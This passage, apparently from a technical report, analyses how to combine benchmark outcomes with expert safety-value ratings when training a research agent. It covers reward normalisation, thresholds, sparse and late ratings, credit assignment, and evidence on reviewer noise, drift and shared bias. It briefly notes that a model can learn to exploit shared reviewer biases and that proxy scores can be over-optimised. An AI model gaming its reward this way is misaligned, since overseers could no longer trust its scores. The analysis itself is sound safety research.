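The team fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They generated four replies to each request, ranked them by a written policy, and adjusted the weights until better replies outscored worse ones by a set margin. Developers could find $w$ for research the same way, by asking experts to rank whole projects. For example, an expert who ranks project B above projects A and D implies a weight between 0.6 and 0.8.

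In a human evaluation, 97.3% of the replies from the model trained with rules contained no disallowed content, and the model answered 97.0% of the requests it should have. For a model trained on human safety ratings, the corresponding figures were 100% and 84.7%. Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand on a smaller model. Multiplying those weights by ten raised the share of safe replies from 96.2% to 98.6% and lowered the share of acceptable requests that the model answered from 90.3% to 87.7%. Two column headings in their appendix appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the main text.

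The method relies on statements that a model can judge easily, such as "this reply contains an apology", rather than ones like "this paper will reduce risks from AI". For research, Goel and colleagues and Falck and colleagues extend the idea by using rubrics with criteria written for each task.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI method that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. They report that OpenAI used it in GPT-5. A seriously unsafe reply gets no reward, so extra helpfulness cannot make up for it as it could if the scores were added. When a full answer would break the rules, the model can still get a reward for a safe partial answer or a useful alternative. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the method produced safer replies to requests that could serve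 either good or bad purposes. A research agent might similarly keep the useful part of a project and drop the hazardous part.

Constrained optimisation brought thresholds into training from human feedback. Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) set thresholds on the separate parts of a combined reward and let the weights of those parts adjust during training. One aim was to limit over-optimisation, in which a proxy's score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. A threshold can help because raising a score beyond it adds no further reward.

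The adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. Suppose developers allow a share $d$ of projects to fall below the minimum rating, and the actual share is $v$. After each batch, the program updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(v-d))$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If 30% of projects fail and the limit is 10%, $\lambda$ rises and failures cost more. Once fewer than 10% fail, it falls again. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots this pattern in a chatbot experiment: the multiplier climbs while the model breaks the limit and falls once it complies. Loosening the limit made the chatbot more helpful and less harmless. At any moment, training with a multiplier resembles training with a weighted sum. The difference is that developers choose how much safety they require and the program finds the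 price.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to GRPO. It gives each output a cost of 1 if it breaks a constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so developers can state limits as percentages. With value ratings, if all eight projects in a group score below the minimum, this pass-or-fail cost is the same for all of them, so the constraint gives none of them an advantage, however large $\lambda$ becomes. It treats a project that scores 3 the same as one that scores 1. Using the shortfall, $\max(0, s_{\min}-s)$, as the cost would reward the agent for improving even while its projects are below the minimum.

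### Why the stated weight is not the effective weight

Developers who set $w=1$ may believe that they have given outcome and safety equal influence. In GRPO, they usually haven't. Let $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the outcome and the rating within a group, and let $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviation of their weighted sum. If $A_o$ and $A_s$ are the advantages that each term would produce alone, the combined advantage is

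$$A = \frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_R}\,A_o + \frac{w\,\sigma_s}{\sigma_R}\,A_s$$

The effective weights are therefore in the ratio $\sigma_o$ to $w\sigma_s$. Girgis and colleagues derive the same rescaling for their multipliers.

In the four-project example, the standard deviation is 0.18 for outcomes and 0.28 for ratings, so at $w=1$ the rating has about 1.55 times as much influence as the outcome. If the reviewers had instead given two projects a 3 and two a 4, the rating's standard deviation would be 0.125 and its influence would fall to about 0.7 times that of the outcome. Reviewers who avoid the ends of the scale therefore weaken the safety term even when $w$ stays the same. If they give every project in the group a 4, the term has no influence.

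Rewards that are added together can differ greatly in scale. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. In a common test in this field, models learn to call software tools and receive a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. If the two are added with equal weights, correctness can change the total by up to 6 points and format by only 1.

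The effective weights also change during training. *SAW* (2026) shows that, on the same test with equal weights, correctness levels off early while the format reward continues to change. If a research agent reached the limit of its benchmark, its outcomes would likewise hardly differ, and the value rating would largely determine the advantages. This shift could be desirable, but the developers wouldn't have chosen it.

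Dividing by $\sigma_R$ causes another problem when outcome and value conflict. At $w=0.7$, the totals for the four projects lie between 1.05 and 1.125. Their standard deviation is 0.028, so GRPO turns these small gaps into advantages of −0.45 for A, 1.34 for B, −1.34 for C and 0.45 for D. The update is as strong as if B had been far better than the others, and it could reverse if one reviewer changed their mind about one project. As Hu and colleagues point out, rewards that move in opposite directions shrink the denominator and enlarge the advantages.

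### Normalising the rewards separately

A popular remedy is to compute an advantage for each reward before combining them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call their version group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. For an outcome and a value rating it computes

$$A = A_o + w\,A_s$$

and then rescales the results across the whole batch of tasks, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

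The simplest example in the GDPO paper has two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one output scores 0 on both rewards and the other scores 1 on only one of them, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better output scores 1 on both, GRPO gives the same advantages. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that second case, before the final rescaling, so a project that is better on both outcome and value is reinforced more strongly than one that is better on outcome alone.

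Separate normalisation makes the stated weights effective, but it changes what they mean. A weight now sets how many standard deviations of outcome one standard deviation of rating is worth, rather than how many units of outcome one unit of rating is worth, and the size of a standard deviation differs from group to group. In the example, a weight of 0.7 under GDPO favours A instead of B, because it corresponds to an ordinary weight of only 0.45. B wins when the GDPO weight is between 0.93 and 1.24. In another group, where outcomes ranged only from 0.70 to 0.72, GDPO would scale those trivial differences up to the size of a real disagreement about safety.

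Two other 2026 methods keep the trade-off set by $w$ and change only the size of the update. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) weights each separate advantage by its reward's standard deviation. The result is the ordinary weighted sum minus its average, divided by $\sigma_o + w\sigma_s$ instead of $\sigma_R$. For the near tie at $w=0.7$, B's advantage is 0.10 instead of 1.34, which reflects how little separates the projects. CorrGRPO also keeps the ordinary sum but uses a denominator based on the correlations between rewards, which would give B about 0.30. Jiang and colleagues defend their weighting by arguing that a reward with more variance carries a stronger signal. This is doubtful for human ratings, since disagreement among reviewers also adds variance.

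The experiments don't settle which method to use. With GDPO, Liu and colleagues raised a small model's average tool-calling accuracy to 32.8%, against 30.2% with GRPO, and also improved its formatting. *Two is better than one* (2026) also reports better results with separate normalisation. Its small model held its peak accuracy through training, while the version that combined rewards before normalising them peaked early and gradually declined. But Jiang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a second reward for keeping answers short. GDPO reached an average accuracy of 13.4%, against 39.0% for a plain weighted sum and 25.8% before training.

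GDPO's final rescaling across the batch may have caused the poor result, because separate normalisation without that step reached 38.8%. But Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without it. In Jiang and colleagues' own tool-calling test on a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 60.1% with the step and 44.3% without it. In Hu and colleagues' coding tests, GDPO and GRPO performed about equally well at three of four model sizes. Removing the division by the standard deviation altogether can also fail. When Liu and colleagues tried it on tool calling, the small model never learned the required format. None of these studies used human ratings as a reward, so they offer only indirect guidance about value ratings.

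For value ratings, the better choice depends on the purpose of $w$. If developers have decided how much outcome reward they would give up for a point of safety value, a method that preserves that trade-off is more suitable. If they only want to keep either term from swamping the other, separate normalisation is closer to what they need. In both cases, they should record $\sigma_o$ and $w\sigma_s$ throughout training, because the stated weight doesn't show which term has more influence.

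Even a correct effective weight may not produce the intended behaviour if one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected how often answers ran over the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better. With this change, accuracy under GDPO on a set of hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

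The same kind of gate could make the outcome reward count only when $s$ reaches a minimum:

$$R = \begin{cases} s + o & \text{if } s \ge s_{\min} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a minimum score of 4, the four projects earn 0.25, 1.35, 0.5 and 1.4. D earns slightly more than B because $s$ has a weight of 1. The gate gives the agent no reward for benchmark gains on work that reviewers consider unimportant, but unlike a strict threshold, it still rewards higher scores both below and above the minimum.

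### When most outputs have no rating

Experts can rate only a fraction of what an agent produces. The worst way to handle a missing rating is to treat it as zero. An output with a poor score of 2 would then get a higher reward than an excellent output that nobody had read, and the agent would learn from which outputs reviewers had time to read instead of from their judgement.

When only some outputs in a group have ratings, it is safer to compute the outcome advantage over the whole group and the rating advantage over only the rated outputs. Unrated outputs get a rating advantage of zero, but their outcomes still count. The two advantages must be separate because a total that includes a rating cannot be compared fairly with one that doesn't.

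Fewer ratings also make the safety term weaker overall. Suppose reviewers rate a random $m$ of the $G$ outputs in a group. If the program uses plain differences from the average, without dividing by a standard deviation, it can restore the expected strength of the term by multiplying those differences by

$$\frac{G-1}{m-1}$$

With two ratings in a group of eight, the correction factor is 7. The average update is then the same as with full ratings, but it is much noisier because it is estimated from two scores instead of eight. The correction fails if reviewers choose which projects to read. If they read only the promising ones, a project that is above average for the whole group can fall below the average of the rated projects.

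The formula fails when $m=1$, because a single rating has nothing in its group to compare with. Developers should therefore concentrate ratings in fewer groups. A hundred ratings cover twelve complete groups of eight, with four left over, and those twelve groups give 84 independent comparisons. The same hundred ratings give 50 comparisons on a wider range of tasks if they are spread over fifty groups, two to a group, and none if each rating is in a separate group.

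Normalising across a batch can undo this planning. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, with a single reward, if only $M$ of $B$ groups contain any differences, the final rescaling multiplies the advantages in those groups by $\sqrt{B/M}$. If the value rating were the only reward and 4 groups in 100 had usable ratings, each of the four would have five times its usual influence, and a few reviewers' opinions about a few tasks would determine the whole update. Developers can also fill in missing ratings with predictions from a proxy reward model.

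### When ratings arrive weeks late

By the time a reviewer has read a long project, further training may have changed the agent that produced it. GRPO is designed for fresh outputs, because it caps each update by comparing the current model's probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) with the probability under the model that wrote it. This works when the model has changed only a little. After weeks of training, many tokens will lie beyond the cap, and the program will either ignore them or learn from text that the current agent would hardly ever write.

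Developers can update the agent on outcomes immediately and add the rating term when it arrives. This is more practical than waiting for the ratings before each update, which would limit the agent to about 17 updates a year if reviews take three weeks. The rating term can be added later if each reward is normalised separately, because Jiang and colleagues show that the combined training signal is then the sum of the signals from the separate rewards, apart from the limits on each update. A reward summed before normalisation cannot be split, since its denominator depends on the missing score. The program has to save every output in the group, the model version that wrote it and the token probabilities so that it can compare the late rating with them.

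Training on stored comparisons works better for very old ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better of two saved outputs relative to the worse one, and needs no new outputs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* combines it with an adjustable multiplier, so this approach can include a threshold on value. However, old comparisons still train the agent on mistakes it may have stopped making, and its new mistakes have not yet been reviewed.

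Thresholds are particularly sensitive to delay. If the agent starts to meet the minimum today but the ratings take three weeks to confirm it, $\lambda$ keeps rising for those three weeks. The weight on safety is then far too high, so the agent gives up more outcome than necessary, then swings back as $\lambda$ falls. The remedy is to adjust $\lambda$ slowly compared with the reviewers' turnaround time.

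### Crediting one score to a long chain of decisions

A research project can involve hundreds of decisions, including which question to ask, which experiment to run and when to stop, yet the reviewers give it one score. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in the output the same advantage. If the agent chose an important question and then wasted half its time on a faulty program, a good rating encourages both. Given enough projects, the errors average out because good decisions appear more often in good projects, but this may take too long when there are few ratings.

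Falck and colleagues had this problem with their figure-reproducing agent, whose runs lasted up to an hour. Their judge, a coding agent, gives each run an overall score and also divides the credit among the agent's turns. If turn $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and weight $u_k$, the program scales the weights so that

$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

and multiplies the advantage of every token in the turn by $u_k$. This moves credit between turns without changing the total.

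Suppose a run has three turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens, in which the agent chooses a question, runs an experiment and writes up the result. The judge rates the choice of question as three times as important per token as the other turns, so the scaled weights are 2.5, 0.83 and 0.83. If the project's advantage is 1.2, tokens in the first turn get an advantage of 3.0 and the others get 1.0.

Falck and colleagues average the scores and the weights over three separate judgements, and they report that this helped keep training stable. They also cite a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues that tried a similar idea with a different formula and got negative results. Their comparison with human experts used rankings of whole runs, so it supports the judge's scores more directly than its division of credit.

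A value rating and an outcome reward probably need different weights across a project's turns. The choice of question may account for most of the project's safety value, while the benchmark result depends more on the experiments. If the program computes a separate advantage for each, it can assign most of the rating to the early turns and most of the outcome reward to the later ones.

Reviewers could supply some of this information by rating a project at several stages. If they rate it $s=0.5$ at the proposal, 0.75 after the results and 0.75 after the final write-up, the program can credit 0.5 to the choice of project, 0.25 to the experiments and nothing to the write-up. The credits always add up to the final rating, and the program compares each one with the credits for the same stage of other projects for that task. Rating all three stages requires three reviews per project instead of one.

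## Reviewer disagreement, drift and shared bias

A value rating can improve the reward only if reviewers' scores track the value of the research. Experts often give the same safety proposal different scores, and they may be making the same mistake when their scores match.

### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

The most direct evidence on safety research comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), who built *TASTE* to test whether AI models can judge research proposals. They first had to find out how well human experts agree, so they recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.

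Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence in each score as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for solo scoring and four for discussion.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals for the same question and noted which one a researcher scored higher. They then checked whether the researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion, ranked the two proposals the same way. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

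| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Solo scores agreed only slightly more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% only for researchers who had both discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence. Discussion did not raise agreement when researchers of all confidence levels were counted. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points. Counting only pairs that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart raised agreement to 83%, but on just 18 comparisons.

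The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no single outside researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore estimated human agreement by drawing one outside score for each proposal and comparing the two, which gave 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

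The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, only just above chance. The gap between this and the 77% human agreement is uncertain because one researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those four proposals, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%.

Disagreement among reviewers also limits how well any model can appear to do, as *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) argues for grant review. The limit here is higher than the 77% agreement between the benchmark's preferences and the outside researchers. If both are right equally often and their errors are independent, each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match about 87% of the preferences.

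These figures measure agreement about overall quality, not safety value alone. Reviewers rated each idea from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time safety researcher, while imagining that they were choosing projects for a four-month fellowship. The instructions encouraged them to think about what would make a difference, but the form had no separate score for reducing risk.

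The reviewers may have given importance less weight than the instructions suggest. Baig and colleagues asked five models which project in each pair would matter more for making advanced AI safer. The models' answers correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23), while their judgements of novelty correlated more strongly (0.36 to 0.51). This could be because reviewers mostly rewarded ideas they had not seen before, or because the models are poor judges of importance.

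### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
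| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Clearer proposals, a literature search and more reading time could prevent many of the disagreements in the third to sixth rows, which make up 37% of the total. Different expectations about facts are harder to resolve because the evidence often does not exist yet. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow specialities. Researchers may still weight the criteria differently even when they have all read carefully and know the same facts. In one discussion, two researchers understood each other but kept their rankings. One liked a proposal because it was the simplest first step, and her partner disliked it because it was unoriginal.

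An appendix to the TASTE paper tests whether discussion helps only because it combines two opinions, which averaging could do with less effort. Researchers with strong confidence agreed with outsiders 59% of the time before discussion. Averaging their solo scores with their partner's gave 57%, while discussion gave 68%. Discussion can correct a misreading that averaging would only dilute. However, the 57% rests on 44 comparisons, so the advantage of discussion could be due to chance.

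Evidence from grant panels is less encouraging. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* cites earlier studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Members of one panel can converge on a view that a different panel would reject. Developers who pay for discussion should therefore test it as Baig and colleagues did, by comparing the results with the ratings of reviewers who did not take part.

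### How averaging reduces random error

Suppose each reviewer's score is the output's real value plus an independent random error. Let $r$ be the reliability of one reviewer's score, and choose units in which the score has a variance of 1. Real differences between outputs then contribute $r$ to the variance, and error contributes $1-r$. Averaging $k$ reviewers leaves the real differences alone and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

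$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. If $r$ is 0.3, the reliability is $1.2/1.9$, or 0.63, with four reviewers and $3/3.7$, or 0.81, with ten. Going from one reviewer to four adds 0.33, while going from four to ten adds only 0.18.

A value near 0.3 is realistic for scientific peer review. In the largest controlled test, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a random 10% of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

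The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews, and if each average came from exactly three, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer. After authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the papers, the correlation was 0.586, so discussion within each committee barely increased the agreement between their scores. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

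Conference records give a similar answer. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared reviewers of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one of two submissions, another reviewer had the same preference 61.0% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance $A$ that two reviewers rank a pair the same way is

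$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

so 61% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.34. The same conversion puts TASTE's solo scores at about 0.09, which would require roughly 40 reviewers for a reliability of 0.8. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to above 0.25. The proposals were also all from one model, which had already discarded its weaker ideas, and similar proposals are harder to rank.

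*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates this kind of noise without sending papers to a second committee. It uses records from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate how often two committees would disagree. With three reviewers per committee, the simulation for 2021 matches the NeurIPS result. Developers who collect several ratings per output could make a similar estimate from their own data.

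Grant reviewers are no more consistent, although far more money depends on them. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, spends around $50 billion a year on health research, about 80% of it through competitive grants. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 in an early study of the National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. At these levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

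Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in how far reviewers strayed from their colleagues' average. Replacing a few eccentric reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, specialists in an application's subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The researchers expect modest gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

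Reviewers seem to disagree to a similar degree about research written by AI. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that reviewers' scores for 95 of the system's papers, each with at least two human reviews, differed by about as much as scores at machine-learning conferences. The reviewers were volunteers, so a paid panel might agree more.

### Slower learning and overrated winners

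Random error slows training but does not change what the agent eventually learns. With one reviewer and $r=0.3$, the score ranks two outputs correctly about 68% of the time. Nearly a third of comparisons therefore push the agent the wrong way, but these errors cancel over many groups. The useful part of the average update is $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ times as strong as with perfect scores.

Noise does more damage when outputs are almost equally valuable. The differences in their scores are then nearly all error, and GRPO enlarges them, as it does whenever scores are close. Asking reviewers how confident they are, as TASTE does, could help, since developers could then omit the rating term for groups in which no reviewer has a firm view.

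Rating errors do not cancel when only the best output is kept. The output with the top score is usually good, but its reviewers have usually overrated it too. The table shows the expected result of picking the highest-scoring of eight outputs, if values and errors are normally distributed and $r=0.3$. The last two columns give the chosen output's lead over the average output, in standard deviations of real value.

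| Reviewers per output | Reliability | Pairs ranked correctly | Lead according to scores | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 68% | 2.60 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 79% | 1.79 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 86% | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 100% | 1.42 | 1.42 |

With one reviewer, the winner appears more than three times as far ahead as it really is. This matters if developers train the agent to imitate only its best outputs, or if they judge its progress by the scores of the projects they selected. The usual correction shrinks each score towards the average:

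$$\text{estimated value} = \text{average} + R_k\,(\text{score} - \text{average})$$

Shrinking scores toward the average can change which output ranks highest when outputs have different numbers of reviewers. Suppose the average is 3. An output with a single score of 5 shrinks to 3.6, while an output with four scores averaging 4.5 shrinks to 3.95 and so ranks higher.

Reviewers also seem to find the best work hard to identify. Of the papers that two NeurIPS committees both reviewed, one committee picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of this is arithmetic, because any two reviewers' choices will overlap less when they each pick only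 a small top group. An agent whose most valuable projects are rare would still face this disagreement about them.

Warnings about harm are also rare, and the evidence that reviewers agree on them is weaker. One NeurIPS committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If any reviewer could have vetoed a project as dangerous, the two committees would have stopped mostly different projects. For such a veto to work, developers need more reviewers assessing harm or a much more specific description of what to flag.

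Finally, noise can hide real improvements. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the reviewers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Pure noise would have given the same result, so the even split is weak evidence that the model had caught up with people.

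### When the same reviewer changes their mind

Reviewers' own ratings also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. In each session, a participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one human idea taken from a recent paper in their field. Participants did not know that the human idea would appear in both sessions.

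The two overall scores for the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). Zhang and colleagues could be confident that a change in a participant's score was more than ordinary fluctuation only if it was about 4.4 points or more on the 0-to-10 scale. Clarity scores were especially unstable, with a reliability of 0.28, compared with 0.60 for originality.

Even 0.59 may overstate how consistently reviewers judge ideas. Each participant had a different repeated idea, so the figure also reflects how generously each person scores in general. Someone who gives everything an 8 would count as perfectly consistent.

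Average scores for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general rise. This is weaker evidence of drift than the paper's title implies. Much of the change could be what Hesselberg and colleagues call occasion noise, a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors for the same person judging the same work differently on different days. Occasion noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it averages out, unlike a rise in generosity across the whole panel.

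Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ideas chosen by a system tuned to the first ratings would still be rated higher in the second round. They adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first-round ratings, then used it to choose six ideas for each participant from a pool of 100. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first-round ideas, but the rating of the repeated idea, which was unchanged, rose by more than that. After subtracting each participant's change in rating for the repeated idea, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower, whereas without a repeated idea Zhang and colleagues would have reported an improvement.

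The corrected result leaves open whether tuning helped. Its confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which allows for a real gain larger than the raw one. Almost half the ideas in the second round had also appeared in the first, which left little room for improvement. When Zhang and colleagues counted only ideas that appeared in only one round, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, which again was too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody could have told from the raw scores whether the ideas or the reviewers had changed.

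The effect of drift on a reward depends on which scores the program compares. If the same reviewers score a whole group in one session, it does no harm for them all to have become more generous, but it does matter if a rule requires a minimum score. Suppose an agent needs an average of 4 and its projects average 3.8. If reviewers become 0.3 points more generous, the agent will pass without having improved. Drift can also be mistaken for progress when the program compares this month's scores with last month's.

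Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some items in every round so that developers can measure the shift and subtract it. One repeated item per reviewer is too few to correct for individual shifts. A single reviewer's rating of that item changes between rounds with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from fluctuation alone, so subtracting the change would usually add more error than it removed. The average change across a panel is more useful, but measuring it to within 0.2 points would take about 480 repeated ratings. Developers would also need to rotate the repeated items, because reviewers may remember a striking project.

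Reviewers' priorities were steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the weights that participants, as a group, gave to criteria such as originality and clarity. A reward built from separate criteria with fixed weights might therefore be more stable over a few weeks than one built from an overall impression. But a safety panel's priorities should change over years as AI systems and their risks change, so fixed weights would become out of date.

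### Errors that more reviewers cannot remove

Averaging works because independent errors cancel. Reviewers with the same training, who read the same papers and know the same people, may also make the same errors. Let reviewer $j$'s score for output $i$ be

$$s_{ij} = v_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $v_i$ is the real value, $b_i$ is an error that all the reviewers share about this output, and $e_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s own error. When $k$ reviewers' scores are averaged, the variance of the error is

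$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

Only the individual error term shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose real value contributes 0.2 to the variance of a single score, shared bias 0.1 and individual error 0.7. The error variance of the panel's average score is then 0.8 with one reviewer, 0.17 with ten and 0.107 with a hundred. Adding more reviewers could reduce it by at most another 0.007, because the shared bias remains.

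Measures of agreement cannot reveal this, because shared bias raises agreement just as real value does. In the example, a single reviewer would have a reliability of 0.3 and a panel of ten 0.81, as in the earlier calculation, but only 54% of the variation in the panel's average would reflect real value. Even for an infinitely large panel, which would agree perfectly with any other panel of the same kind, the share would be only 67%. Human agreement in TASTE has this limitation, because all ten researchers came from two organisations, and the people who checked the preferences belonged to the same small community as the people who supplied them.

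A shared bias distorts training only if it favours some kinds of output over others. The model can learn to exploit such biases during training, which makes them more dangerous than random errors of the same size.

Bao and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence about what scientists favour in AI-generated ideas. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses. For each paper, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background but left out the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six AI systems then proposed hypotheses from this material. Each author rated five distinct hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. The team received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists and later used them to train a model of scientists'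 preferences.

Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. Even among ideas with the same quality ratings, they were more willing to adopt the ones closer to their own hypotheses. If everyone on a panel works on the same approach to AI safety, this preference becomes a shared bias, and the agent would receive a higher reward for extending that approach than for an equally valuable alternative.

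Some of this preference may reflect knowledge rather than bias. The authors already knew the results of their own study of the puzzle. If their hypothesis had succeeded, they had good reason to rate a similar one as highly probable. Reviewers of an agent's new research usually won't have such results, so the same preference would be harder to justify.

The scientists also cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. In the team's statistical model, a one-point increase in rated probability went with an increase of 0.31 in willingness to adopt, against 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. This preference makes sense for someone deciding how to spend the next two years of a career, but less so for an agent that can try hundreds of ideas with little effort and needs only a few to succeed. A panel with this preference would undervalue long shots, including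 those with high expected value.

Safety researchers may be different. In TASTE, their preferences correlated negatively (−0.29 to −0.42) with models' judgements of which project a small team was more likely to finish, so they tended to choose the project that looked harder. This may be because reviewers were instructed not to worry much about whether a project fitted into four months. If so, developers can partly control the balance between ambition and caution through the instructions they give reviewers.

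A more varied panel can turn some shared bias into individual error, which averages out. Suppose the shared bias in the numerical example belongs to one school of thought, and another school has an unrelated bias of the same size. Five reviewers from each school would cut the shared-bias variance from 0.1 to 0.05, and the total error variance from 0.17 to 0.12. The reviewers would agree less often, but their average would be more accurate. Developers who select reviewers for high agreement could easily make the panel less varied and its average less accurate. Hesselberg and colleagues make a similar point about grant panels, where very high agreement may mean that the members are too alike to notice what the others miss.

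AI assistance could unintentionally reduce variety among reviewers. Bao and colleagues simulate a field in which many studies rely on the same AI tools. Adding studies reduces the independent errors but not the errors that come from the tools. Similarly, if reviewers all ask the same model to summarise a long project and the summary omits a flaw, they will probably all miss it, and their agreement will look reassuring. Partly for this reason, *FARS* records whether reviewers used language models, since this help may affect what they notice even when they choose the scores themselves.

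Developers cannot measure a panel's shared bias by collecting more ratings from the same panel, so they need outside evidence. They could ask reviewers to rate older research without telling them what became of it, then compare the scores with how useful the work proved to be. This check would be partial, because experts may recognise the work and the most important safety research often has no clear outcome even years later.

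### When reviewers want different things

The equations so far assume that every output has one real value and that reviewers who disagree about it are making errors. This is reasonable when one of them has misread the proposal, but wrong when they understand it equally well and want different things from research.

Suppose an agent proposes two projects. Project A would test whether medical chatbots give worse advice to some ethnic groups, and project B would test whether an AI system might resist being shut down. Reviewers concerned mainly with present harms give A a 5 and B a 2, while those concerned mainly with future catastrophes give A a 2 and B a 5. On a panel of ten with six from the first group, A averages 3.8 and B 3.2. If the developers replace two members of the first group with two from the second, the averages swap.

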